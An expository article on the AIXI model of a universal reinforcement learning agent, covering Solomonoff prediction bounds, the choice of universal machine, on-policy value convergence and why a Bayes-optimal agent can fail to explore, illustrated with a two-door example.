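# Whether universal prediction guarantees optimal action in universal reinforcement learning agents

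## Environments, policies and how AIXI is put together

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learning agent, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error to collect reward in surroundings they do not know at the start. AIXI combines a predictor with a planner. The predictor uses Ray Solomonoff's method for forecasting how a sequence of data will continue, and its total error stays bounded whenever a computer program could have generated the data. The planner, which has unlimited computing time, considers every possible course of action and takes the one with the highest expected reward. Because the error bound applies to forecasts rather than actions, it leaves open the question of whether an agent with this predictor and a perfect planner acts well in every environment that a program could produce.

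### The cycle of action and percept

At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal. The agent can base its actions only on the history, which is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. It generally needs the whole history because the next percept may depend on anything that happened earlier.

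A policy, π, is a rule that gives the next action after any history, or a probability for each action if the policy randomizes. An environment, ν, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept after any history and action. The true environment, the one the agent faces, is written μ. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each percept. The only restriction is that a percept cannot depend on later actions.

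Most work on reinforcement learning assumes more than this. It usually models the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the latest observation contains everything relevant to what follows, so the agent needs no memory. In the general problem, the agent may see only part of what matters, the number of possible situations may be infinite, and the agent may be unable to recover from a mistake. Leike contrasts a video game, which restarts after the player loses, with a robot that drives off a cliff. The one remaining simplification is that the agent is outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a chess program but often false for a robot, whose computer is part of the world it acts on.

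### Discounting and value

The agent's aim is reward over the whole future, but a sum over infinitely many steps may itself be infinite, and two infinite sums give no basis for a choice. So the theory discounts. It fixes a weight γₜ for the reward of each step t, with weights small enough to add up to a finite number, and writes Γₜ for the sum of the weights from step t onwards. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h of t − 1 steps, is then

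V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) · E(γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …)

where E is the expectation when π chooses the actions and ν produces the percepts from h onwards. Division by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1. A policy that receives reward 1 at every step has value 1.

An agent stands in front of two doors and opens one at each step. The left door always gives a reward of 0.5. The right door always gives 1 in one environment, the rich one, and 0 in another, the empty one. Discounting is geometric, with γₜ = γ^t and constant γ = 0.9, so the first reward carries 10 per cent of the total weight, the second 9 per cent, the third 8.1 per cent, and so on. If the agent tries the right door once, gets no reward, and opens the left door from then on, its value at the outset in the empty environment is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is 0.05 less than if it had always opened the left door.

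| Policy | Value in the rich environment | Value in the empty environment |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always right | 1 | 0 |
| Right once, then whichever door pays more | 1 | 0.45 |

An optimal policy for an environment reaches the highest possible value there after every history. Such a policy exists for every environment if rewards are bounded, the discount weights have a finite sum, and there are finitely many actions and percepts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) assumes these conditions throughout. No single policy is optimal in both the rich and the empty environment, because its first action would have to be right in one and left in the other, and the agent has no evidence before it first acts. If the agent knew μ, it would only have to plan. Reinforcement learning is difficult because the agent has to earn reward while still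 finding out what μ is.

Discounting also determines how far ahead the agent has to plan. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that hold all but a small fraction ε of the remaining discount weight, and an agent that plans only that far loses at most ε of the value. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the effective horizon is always 44 steps. With γₜ = 1/t² and the same ε, it is roughly 99 times the number of steps the agent has already taken, so it grows as the agent ages.

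### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal mixture

An agent that does not know μ needs a list of candidate environments and a weight for each. Both come from the theory of computation. A universal Turing machine is an idealized computer that can simulate any other Turing machine when given the right program. For a fixed universal machine U, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program on U that prints x and halts. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly cannot be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself.

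K(x) depends on U, but replacing U with another universal machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that depends on the two machines and not on x. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, therefore took AIXI to depend only slightly on the machine and counted the choice of machine among the "unimportant details".

Leike and Hutter use a very large class of candidate environments. It contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, producing better and better lower bounds, though the program may be unable to compute how close they are to the true values. Such an environment is called a lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure. The probabilities of the next percept may add up to less than 1, and one can read the missing part as the chance that the environment ends or that the agent dies. The class includes every environment that a program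 can simulate, random or not, such as chess against any programmable opponent, a slot machine or a simulated laboratory.

The class is large because the results about learning hold only if μ belongs to it, and a larger class makes that a weaker assumption. Leike considers even the physical universe a plausible member, since the current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable and a system of finite volume and energy holds only a finite amount of information. There is also a technical reason for choosing this class, which is that its members can be listed by listing programs, and a suitably weighted average of the whole list is again a member. But a class this large also includes unnatural environments, such as one that behaves like an ordinary environment until the agent first opens a certain door and gives no reward from then on.

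Each environment ν receives the prior weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the complexity of ν's position in the list. One extra bit halves the weight and ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. This is Occam's razor in numerical form, with the difference that no candidate drops out merely for being complicated. The weights add up to at most 1 because the machine's programs are prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The universal mixture ξ is the weighted average

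ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

with the sum running over all ν in the class. The double bar separates the percepts, which have probabilities, from the actions, which are inputs. A second recipe gives U the agent's actions and a stream of coin flips in place of a program, and takes ξ to be the probability that U prints the percepts. For a given machine the two recipes need not produce the same numbers, but Leike and Hutter treat them as equivalent. Where there are no actions at all, ξ is Solomonoff's predictor.

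AIXI learns by reweighting environments. After a history h, the weight of ν becomes 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(h)/ξ(h), where ν(h) is the probability that ν gives to the percepts in h when it receives the actions in h. An environment therefore gains weight relative to those that gave the percepts a lower probability. If ν is deterministic, one wrong prediction permanently reduces its weight to zero. Hutter's retrospective, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), describes AIXI's learning as the elimination of machines that the history has contradicted.

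### From the mixture to an action

A policy is Bayes-optimal for a mixture if no policy has a higher expected value under that mixture, after any history. AIXI is a Bayes-optimal policy for a universal mixture. Strictly speaking the name covers a family of agents, one for each choice of universal machine and discount weights, and where two actions come out exactly equal the definition allows either. For an agent that plans up to step m, the action at step t is

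aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

Here Σ(eₜ) is a sum over all possible percepts at step t, max(aₜ₊₁) is the maximum over all possible actions at step t + 1, and argmax selects the action that attains the maximum. Hutter's version sums undiscounted rewards up to a fixed horizon.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out, starting with ξ, which is evaluated on the actual past followed by one imagined future. ξ is a sum over environments, and each environment contributes its prior weight, times the probability it gave to the past, times the probability it gives to the imagined future. The product of the first two factors is the environment's posterior weight, up to a constant that doesn't affect any choice. ξ therefore averages the environments' predictions using their posterior weights, and it is the whole predictor.

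The rest of AIXI is the planner. It multiplies the probability of each imagined future by the discounted reward in that future, and then works backwards from step m. It averages over the last percept, takes the best last action, averages over the percept before that, and so on until only the present action is left. Maxima and sums have to alternate because the agent will choose aₜ₊₁ after it has seen eₜ. The resulting plan can branch ("right, and then right again if that gave a reward, otherwise left"), which a fixed list of actions cannot do. The planner also has to look beyond the next reward. In Hutter's example of a series of chess games, the only reward comes for a win at the end of a game, so an agent that maximized only the next reward would play very badly.

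Suppose that only the rich and the empty environment have nonzero weight, and that the shortest program for the rich one is two bits longer. Their weights are then in the ratio 1 to 4, so the mixture gives the rich environment probability 0.2. If the agent opens the right door, it sees a reward of 1 with probability 0.2, which rules out the empty environment, and the best continuation brings the total value to 1. With probability 0.8 it sees no reward and returns to the left door, for a total value of 0.45. The expected value of opening the right door first is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.56. Always opening the left door gives 0.5, and opening it once before trying the right door gives 0.554, so the Bayes-optimal agent opens the right door immediately. If the rich environment's program were four bits longer instead of two, its probability would be 1/17, the value of trying the right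 door first would fall to 0.48, and the Bayes-optimal agent would open the left door.

No term in the formula rewards curiosity for its own sake. The agent tries an unfamiliar action only when the reward it expects to gain from what it might learn exceeds the reward it expects to give up, with both calculated under ξ. Even with only two actions and two percepts, planning 44 steps ahead means considering about 3 × 10²⁶ possible futures. ξ is also not computable, so AIXI can be studied mathematically but not run as defined.

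Leike later corrected one detail of the formula, which multiplies rewards by the probability of the whole future up to step m. If an environment ends before step m, the rewards received before it ended are not counted. Leike's version weights each reward by the probability of the percepts up to that reward only. He calls the correction minor, and it does not change the roles of ξ and the planner.

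That division comes from how Hutter built the agent. He began with the planner for a known environment, which is optimal by construction, and replaced μ with ξ. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, his first paper on the model, appeared in April 2000 and claimed strong arguments that it is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". A report of December 2000, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, claimed optimal behaviour in any computable environment, and the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2005. Hutter argued for these claims by analogy with prediction, reasoning that ξ converges to μ and that the planner is optimal once it has μ. In a 2003 article, however, he stated the claim as an expectation that AIXI would prove universally optimal, and he conceded that the convergence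 of ξ to μ is not enough to make AIXI's behaviour converge to that of the agent that knows μ.

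## What Solomonoff prediction guarantees

Without the actions, AIXI's universal mixture ξ is Solomonoff's predictor. A sequence arrives one symbol at a time, and before each arrival ξ assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. The sequence is drawn from an unknown distribution μ in the class that ξ averages over. Solomonoff published the method in 1964 and, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gave the first estimate of its error 14 years later. He showed that the squared differences between ξ's probabilities and μ's, summed over an infinite future, have an upper bound set by the Kolmogorov complexity of μ.

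### The central bound

The proof rests on one property of mixtures. ξ(x₁…xₙ) is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each candidate distribution, and μ's own term is w(μ) · μ(x₁…xₙ), where w(μ) is the prior weight of μ. Leaving out all the other terms cannot make the sum larger, so

ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x₁…xₙ)

for every finite sequence. This property is dominance. If w(μ) is 1/8, a sequence that μ produces with probability 0.4 has a probability of at least 0.05 under ξ, and the factor of 1/8 stays the same however long the sequence gets.

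It follows that the ratio μ(x₁…xₙ)/ξ(x₁…xₙ) is at most 1/w(μ), and its logarithm at most ln(1/w(μ)). Since this is true of every sequence, it is also true of the average over the sequences that μ produces. That average is the relative entropy between μ and ξ, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero only if they agree. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each taken given the symbols before it, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. With dₜ for the relative entropy between the two forecasts of symbol t alone, and E for the expectation under μ,

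E(d₁ + … + dₙ) = E ln(μ(x₁…xₙ)/ξ(x₁…xₙ)) ≤ ln(1/w(μ)) = K(μ) ln 2

where the last step inserts the weight w(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)). The right-hand side does not contain n, so the bound covers the infinite sum as well.

The squared error of a forecast is the squared difference between the true probability and ξ's probability, summed over the possible next symbols. It is never larger than the relative entropy dₜ, so its sum over time is also at most K(μ) ln 2. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* states this bound for any finite set of symbols. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives half as much, ½ K(μ) ln 2, up to an additive constant. The two bounds agree because the second is for binary sequences and counts only the squared error in the probability of a 0, which equals the squared error in the probability of a 1.

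If K(μ) is 100 bits, the expected sum of squared errors is at most about 69. The forecast for a given symbol can then be off by more than 0.1 at about 6,900 steps at most, on average, and the chance of more than 690,000 such steps is below 1 per cent. Because the total is finite, the error also converges to zero with probability 1. But the bound does not specify when the errors occur. A short program can print a billion zeros and then ones forever, and at the switch ξ may well assign a probability close to 1 to another zero.

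### Counting wrong guesses

Suppose the predictor always guesses the symbol it considers most probable. If the source is deterministic, meaning that it produces one fixed sequence x, such as the binary digits of π, then the predictor makes at most K(x) wrong guesses. To see why, note that ξ(x₁…xₙ) is the sum, over all candidates, of each candidate's prior weight times the probability it gave to the first n symbols. When a guess is wrong, ξ gave the wrong symbol at least as much probability as the right one, so the right one had at most ½, and the sum falls to half or less. After N wrong guesses, the sum is at most 2^(−N). But the candidate that produces x gives every symbol of x probability 1, so it always contributes its full prior weight, and the sum cannot fall below 2^(−K(x)). Therefore N ≤ K(x). On a sequence of complexity 100, for example, the predictor guesses wrong at most 100 times,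 even if the sequence never ends.

This bound cannot be improved in general. For example, there are eight sequences that start with three arbitrary bits and continue with zeros. If each has a weight of 1/8, the halving argument gives a bound of log₂ 8 = 3 wrong guesses, and any deterministic guessing rule gets all of the first three bits wrong on one of the eight sequences.

If the source is random, even an informed predictor, which uses μ itself, goes on making errors. For a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten, the best rule is to guess heads every time, and one guess in ten is wrong. The useful quantity here is the excess of the universal predictor's errors over the informed predictor's. With N(ξ) and N(μ) for their expected numbers of errors up to some step, and S for the summed squared error up to that step, Hutter proved that

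N(ξ) − N(μ) ≤ 2S + 2√(N(μ) · S)

Since S never exceeds K(μ) ln 2, the universal predictor makes at most on the order of √N(μ) more errors than the informed predictor, which makes N(μ). With K(μ) = 100, the excess is at most about 1,800 errors when the informed predictor has made 10,000, and at most about 16,800, or less than 2 per cent, when it has made a million. Hutter also showed that no other predictor can make significantly fewer errors than the universal one, and that for each predictor there is a class containing a source on which that predictor's excess essentially reaches a slightly sharper form of this bound.

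The convergence of ξ to μ would not have been enough to prove this, because a guess can change when a probability hardly moves. For a fair coin, ξ might put the probability of heads at 0.501 after one toss and 0.499 after the next, which changes the guess from heads to tails. Such changes add little to the probability of a wrong guess. If s is the squared error at one step, the universal predictor's probability of a wrong guess at that step exceeds the informed predictor's by at most √(2s). For the fair coin, the change adds nothing, because heads and tails are equally likely to be wrong.

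### A computable source and an unlimited computer

The results so far require w(μ) to be positive, so the source μ must belong to the class. Hutter's bounds also hold if μ is outside the class but is a weighted average of finitely many members. If some member stays within a relative entropy c of μ over the whole sequence, the bound grows only by c. The theorem gives no bound for a source that no program approximates.

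In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) finds it hard to evaluate the claim that nature produces only computable sequences, and he discusses a way to do without it, which is to treat the members of the class as rival predictors instead of possible sources. Each predictor's loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came. Dominance then implies that ξ's total loss exceeds that of predictor i by at most ln(1/w(i)) on every sequence, whatever produced it. So if any predictor in the pool does well, ξ does nearly as well. The difficulty is that the natural pool consists of the computable predictors, and ξ is not computable.

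No computable predictor can have the guarantee that ξ has, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. Given any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs it on the bits so far and prints a next bit to which the predictor gave probability at most ½. The output is a computable sequence, so ξ eventually predicts it almost perfectly, whereas the computable predictor never does better than a coin toss. Programs can approximate ξ's forecasts, and their output approaches the right value if they run forever. But each forecast is a ratio of two quantities that the program approximates separately, so a later approximation of the ratio may be worse than an earlier one. To use a forecast, one has to stop the program at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

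Sterkenburg also disputes what the theorem implies about Occam's razor. Simplicity enters the derivation only in the last step, where 2^(−K(μ)) replaces w(μ), and any other positive weights would also give dominance and a finite bound. He concludes that dominance accounts for the predictor's reliability and that simplicity adds nothing clear to the explanation. This seems right about convergence in the limit, but the weights do determine the size of the bound for each source. Because they cannot add up to more than 1, raising one source's weight to lower its bound leaves less weight for the others. Hutter argues that 2^(−K) is the optimal choice, but he himself calls this an Occam's razor argument, so it will not persuade someone who doubts the razor.

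### The choice of machine

Replacing the universal machine U with another one, V, changes K by at most a constant, because U can run an interpreter for V's programs. If the interpreter is c bits long, anything that has a program of 500 bits on V has one of at most 500 + c bits on U, and an interpreter in the other direction gives the reverse bound with its own constant. This is the invariance theorem. If the change of machine costs 1,000 bits, it adds at most 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693, to the bound on the summed squared error, and at most 1,000 wrong guesses to the bound for a deterministic source. The cost is paid once, so it becomes negligible per symbol as the sequence grows. (AIXI's behaviour has no comparable theorem.)

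The theorem puts no limit on the size of c. For any finite string z, we can build a machine that prints z when its program is the single bit 0, and otherwise deletes a leading 1 and runs the rest of the program on U. The new machine is universal, and no object's complexity on it is more than one bit greater than on U. But z has complexity 1 on the new machine, even if z is a million coin flips with a complexity of about a million bits on U. So the constant is 1 in one direction and about a million in the other. If we choose two machines in advance, the constant stays fixed as the data accumulate, but if we choose them after seeing the sequence, the difference between its complexities on the two machines can be, in Sterkenburg's words, "literally anything".

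*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes how the choice of universal machine can change a simple prediction. After ten zeros, most people expect another zero. In an ordinary programming language, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the one for ten zeros followed by ones. On a suitably contrived machine it is longer, and the Solomonoff prior for that machine makes a one more likely. The problem is related to Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds. All emeralds observed so far are green, but they are also all "grue", a word that applies to green things already observed and to blue things not yet observed. Whether "all emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds are grue" depends on which words are basic in the language. Unless there is a reason to prefer the ordinary machine, the theory does not explain why one should expect a zero.

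Defending the theory in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter grant that a suitably chosen machine can predict any continuation of a short sequence, but argue that the forecasts become independent of the choice of machine as the sequence grows. They add that one can put prior knowledge, even all of science, before the data so that the sequence is long from the start.

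A theorem supports convergence. Any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so they agree about which events have probability zero. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that when priors agree in this way, their forecasts merge with probability 1, including forecasts about the entire remaining future. On some sequences two such priors never agree, but those sequences have probability zero. The proposal about prior knowledge is weaker. Prior knowledge helps once the universal machine is fixed, but all of science is still a finite string, and for any continuation of that string, some universal machine has a prior that predicts it.

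Neth accepts the convergence reply for the sake of argument and asks whether it is compatible with using a computable approximation, the usual answer to the complaint that nobody can compute the prior. By Putnam's construction, every computable prior assigns probability zero to some computable sequence, but another approximation may assign that sequence a positive probability. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem then no longer applies. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart later proved that, in such a case, one of the two priors assigns a positive probability to shared evidence driving them towards maximal disagreement. One could insist on approximations that assign probability zero to the same events, but they would then all rule out some computable sequence in advance, which Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid.

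So a defender of Solomonoff prediction can appeal to convergence or to computable approximations, but not both. The defender could reply that the approximations are only tools for reporting probabilities that remain uncomputable, but Neth doubts that a physical agent could hold such probabilities. The dilemma matters less for Hutter's AIXI, which has the uncomputable prior by definition, than for a program built to imitate it. Both depend on the choice of universal machine in the short run, and no theorem about the limit removes that dependence.

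### When good forecasts are enough for good decisions

Some decisions inherit the predictor's guarantee. Hutter's example is a person who chooses each morning between an umbrella and sunglasses, with these losses:

| Choice | Loss if sunny | Loss if rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sunglasses | 0 | 1 |

If the probability of rain is p, the umbrella has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.2p and the sunglasses have an expected loss of p, so the umbrella is better when p is above 1/8. When the true probability is 0.3 and ξ assigns rain a probability of 0.2, the person still takes the umbrella, so the forecast error adds no loss. If ξ instead assigns 0.1, the person takes the sunglasses, and the expected loss that day is 0.14 higher.

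Let L(ξ) be the total expected loss of someone who always takes the option with the least expected loss under ξ, and L(μ) the loss of someone who does the same with the true probabilities. For losses between 0 and 1,

L(ξ) − L(μ) ≤ 2D + 2√(L(μ) · D)

where D is the summed relative entropy, which is again at most K(μ) ln 2. The form is that of the bound on wrong guesses, with D in place of the summed squared error. The replacement is necessary, as Hutter shows with a counterexample. Suppose that K(μ) is 100 and that the informed person loses 0.15 a day on average. Over 10,000 days the uninformed person loses at most about 0.08 a day more, and over a million days at most about 0.007 a day more. The same reasoning covers bets on events that the gambler cannot influence. If some way of betting makes a steady average profit, betting by ξ eventually becomes profitable too, and Hutter bounds the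 time this takes.

The guarantee carries over because the person's choice doesn't affect the weather. By evening the person knows whether it rained, and therefore what loss either choice would have brought, so they learn as much from a bad choice as from a good one. Today's choice also doesn't affect tomorrow's options, so minimizing the next loss is enough and they don't need to plan ahead.

Even when AIXI's only task is to predict, the error bound proved for it is much weaker than the one for Solomonoff's predictor. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter considers an agent that guesses the next bit of a computable sequence x and receives a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The agent needs no other observation, since the guess and the reward together reveal the bit. An agent that knows the source behaves like the informed predictor. For AIXI with a horizon of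 one step, which maximizes only the next reward, Hutter proved that the number of wrong guesses is finite. His bound is about 2^K(x), up to a constant factor, compared with K(x) for Solomonoff's predictor. For a sequence of complexity 100, these bounds are roughly 10³⁰ and 100 wrong guesses.

The halving argument fails because AIXI's mixture includes environments that react to the guess and some that never give a reward. If these carry much of the weight, the probability of a reward is below ½ for both guesses. Receiving no reward is then consistent with most of the remaining weight, so a wrong guess may remove very little of it. Hutter could show only that each wrong guess eliminates at least one of the roughly 2^K(x) programs of about K(x) bits or fewer, which limits the number of errors to about 2^K(x). If the mixture contains only passive environments, in which actions do not influence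 the data, AIXI reduces to the predictor and recovers its bounds. The full mixture does not build in the assumption that guesses leave the sequence unchanged. Hutter suspected that a bound proportional to K(x) still holds, because he could not construct a sequence on which the agent does worse, but he had no proof. He also left the case of longer horizons open.

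## Why an agent learns only about the actions it takes

An agent's history records only what followed the actions it took, not what would have followed other actions. This doesn't matter for forecasting the weather, but it matters a lot for AIXI. AIXI provably learns how much reward its own policy will earn, but it may never learn what other policies would have earned.

### On-policy value convergence

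Let an agent follow a policy π, and write ν^π for the distribution over histories that π and an environment ν produce together. If the true environment μ has positive weight in the mixture ξ, then

V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

with probability 1, as the history h that π and μ produce gets longer. V(π, ξ, h) is the value the agent expects from its policy, which is the average of π's values in all candidate environments, weighted by their posterior weights. V(π, μ, h) is the value the policy really has. This result is on-policy value convergence, where "on-policy" means that it concerns the actions the agent takes.

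Hutter's 2005 book has a weaker version, in which the difference goes to zero on average over all possible histories. Leike proved the version above, which also rules out an agent that keeps making bad errors forever while its average error goes to zero. For example, suppose an agent's estimate is badly wrong at one random step in each successive stretch of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... steps. The chance of a bad error at any particular step goes to zero, so the average error over histories does too, even though every stretch contains a bad error.

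The proof begins with dominance, as the error bound for Solomonoff's predictor does. Once we fix the policy, the actions are simply further symbols in the sequence, and π contributes the same factors to ξ^π(h) and to μ^π(h). So

ξ^π(h) ≥ w(μ) · μ^π(h)

for every history h, where w(μ) is the prior weight of μ. The same inequality holds for events that involve the whole infinite future, such as "the agent receives a reward of 1 infinitely often". An event that has probability zero under ξ^π therefore has probability zero under μ^π as well. Mathematicians call this condition absolute continuity.

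### Merging of opinions

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem about merging forecasts requires absolute continuity. The theorem measures disagreement by the total variation distance between two distributions, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines as the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. The distance between the forecasts of the entire future under ξ^π and μ^π goes to zero with μ^π-probability 1.

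This follows from the behaviour of the ratio ξ^π(h)/μ^π(h), which by dominance never falls below w(μ). Under μ^π, the ratio's expected value after the next step is never higher than its present value. Since the ratio is also non-negative, a theorem by Joseph Doob implies that it converges to a limit. Once it has nearly settled, further data can hardly change it. Any continuation to which ξ^π and μ^π gave clearly different probabilities would change it, so they must nearly agree about the continuations that are likely to occur. Without the lower bound w(μ), the ratio could keep halving forever, and the forecasts would never have to agree.

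A forecaster can agree with the true distribution about which finite histories are possible and still fail to merge with it. Leike gives the example of two coins, one of which lands heads two times in three and the other one time in three. Both can produce every finite sequence of tosses. But "heads make up more than half of the tosses in the long run" has probability 1 for one coin and 0 for the other, and someone who is certain of the wrong coin never learns anything from the tosses. A forecaster who spreads belief evenly over all possible biases does learn to predict the next toss, but gives probability zero to any exact long-run frequency, including the true one, so the forecasts of the infinite future do not merge. The universal mixture avoids this problem because its candidates form a list and each has a positive weight. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity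 is essentially necessary for merging as well as sufficient, and the assumption that μ belongs to the class is what guarantees it here.

*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, in its Bayesian interpretation, concerns only what one forecaster believes about future agreement with another. By contrast, on-policy convergence is a claim about what will happen, because we assume that μ is the environment that generates the agent's percepts.

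The last step of the proof goes from forecasts to values. A policy's value is the expectation of a number between 0 and 1. The expectations of such a number under two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions. For example, if the two distributions' probabilities for every event are within 0.02 of each other, the values differ by at most 0.02. Since the distance goes to zero, so does the error in the value.

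When the effective horizon is bounded, an agent can estimate its policy's value accurately without full merging. An agent with γ = 0.9 has 99 per cent of its discount weight in the next 44 steps. If its forecasts of those steps are within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the true distribution, its estimate of its policy's value is off by at most 0.03, whatever it believes about later steps.

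### The step that is missing

To show that AIXI acts well, one would have to compare it with the best policy for μ. Let π be AIXI's own policy and π* a policy that is optimal in μ. The natural argument is the chain

V(π, μ, h) ≈ V(π, ξ, h) ≥ V(π*, ξ, h) ≈ V(π*, μ, h)

which would mean that AIXI earns nearly as much as π*. On-policy convergence justifies the claim that V(π, μ, h) ≈ V(π, ξ, h). The inequality is true because the planner chooses the policy with the highest value under ξ. But the argument also needs V(π*, ξ, h) ≈ V(π*, μ, h), which means that the mixture must estimate the value of π* correctly, and AIXI may not be following π*.

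The convergence theorem holds for every policy, including π*, but only along the histories that the policy itself produces. An agent that followed π* would therefore learn the value of π*. AIXI's history comes from π, and along that history the theorem does not constrain V(π*, ξ, h) unless the two policies behave alike. Leike and Hutter likewise write that AIXI predicts its percepts with a small total error, as Solomonoff's predictor does, and learns the value of its own actions, but in general does not learn the value of actions it does not take.

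An agent can also fail at its task without a forecast error in this sense. For example, an agent rewarded for guessing the bits of a sequence can guess wrong at a step where ξ correctly forecast that the guess would earn nothing.

### The agent that never opens the right door

The two doors show how large the gap can be. Suppose the mixture gives a weight of 0.4 to the rich environment, where the right door gives a reward of 1, and a weight of 0.6 to the empty one, where it gives 0. Hutter proves in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that a policy's value under a mixture is the weighted average of its values in the environments. Always opening the right door is therefore worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, while always opening the left door is worth 0.5.

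A Bayes-optimal agent can also try the right door once and go back if the environment is empty. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the discounting. For a rather impatient agent with γ = 0.3, the next reward carries 70 per cent of the total weight. If the environment is rich, trying the right door raises the agent's value from 0.5 to 1. The chance of this is 0.4, so the expected gain is 0.2. If the environment is empty, the agent forgoes one reward of 0.5, which lowers its value by 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The chance of this is 0.6, so the expected loss is 0.21. Trying the right door therefore has an expected value of 0.49, compared with 0.5 for staying with the left door, so the agent opens the left door.

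Suppose the environment is in fact rich. The agent opens the left door and receives 0.5, as it expected. Both environments assigned probability 1 to this reward, so Bayes's rule leaves the weights at 0.4 and 0.6. Because γ is constant, the agent faces the same decision at every step and keeps opening the left door forever. After a million steps it has collected 500,000 in reward and missed another 500,000.

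| Policy | Value the agent expects | True value in the rich environment |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always right | 0.4 | 1 |

The agent estimates the value of its own policy exactly from the start, so on-policy convergence holds trivially. Its predictions are also perfect. The bound from prediction theory allows a total relative entropy of up to ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92, between the mixture's forecasts and the truth, and here the total is zero. The agent's only error is in the value it estimates for a policy it never follows.

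Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, uses this observation to measure how much an agent has left to learn. For each candidate environment, Leike takes a policy that is optimal there and compares its value in that environment with the agent's estimate of its value. The exploration potential is the posterior-weighted average of the absolute differences. Here it is 0.4 × |1 − 0.4| + 0.6 × |0.5 − 0.5| = 0.24. Leike proves that an agent which acts greedily on its estimates falls short of the optimal value by at most its on-policy error plus the ratio of the exploration potential to the posterior weight of the true environment. In the rich environment this bound is 0 + 0.24/0.4 = 0.6, and the actual shortfall is 0.5. On-policy convergence removes the on-policy error, but the exploration potential stays at 0.24 as long as the agent keeps opening the left door.

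The agent could compute this number without knowing μ. But the number is also 0.24 when the environment is empty, in which case the left door is the best choice. So the agent can tell from the number that something is still unknown, but not whether knowing it would change anything.

### Choices that select the data

Unlike a weather forecaster's beliefs, the agent's beliefs influence which data it receives. The agent considers the right door a poor bet, so it leaves the door shut and gets no evidence that could change its estimate. The mixture predicts that opening the right door yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, but no percept can count for or against this prediction unless the agent opens the door.

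The guarantee holds again if, after each step, a screen shows the reward the other door would have given. The agent then knows after one step which environment it is in, and in the rich environment it loses 0.5 once instead of at every step. The person choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses could also see how the other choice would have turned out.

The errors that persist are mostly underestimates of an action's value. If an agent overrates an action, it tends to take it, and on-policy learning then corrects the estimate. But the agent has no reason to take an action it underrates, so that estimate can stay too low forever. This is why Leike and Hutter can construct priors under which AIXI follows almost any chosen policy, because it expects every departure from that policy to be disastrous.

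The agent reasons correctly. Given its weights, the left door is the better choice, and in the empty environment choosing it is the best policy. Hutter notes that the best value under a mixture cannot exceed the weighted average of the best values in its environments, and the difference is the value lost by not knowing which environment is the true one. An agent told the environment in advance could expect 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, compared with this agent's 0.5. Hutter's paper treats how close a Bayes-optimal policy comes to the optimum in the true environment as a separate question.

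### More computation, better models and more time

The agent in the example already computes its posterior weights exactly, and its planner considers every possible future. Its history is equally probable in the rich and the empty environment, so no further calculation on that history could tell them apart. Leike contrasts this with chess and Go, which become trivial for a player with unlimited computing power because the rules are known and only the search is hard. A reinforcement learning agent with the same power would still lack information about its environment.

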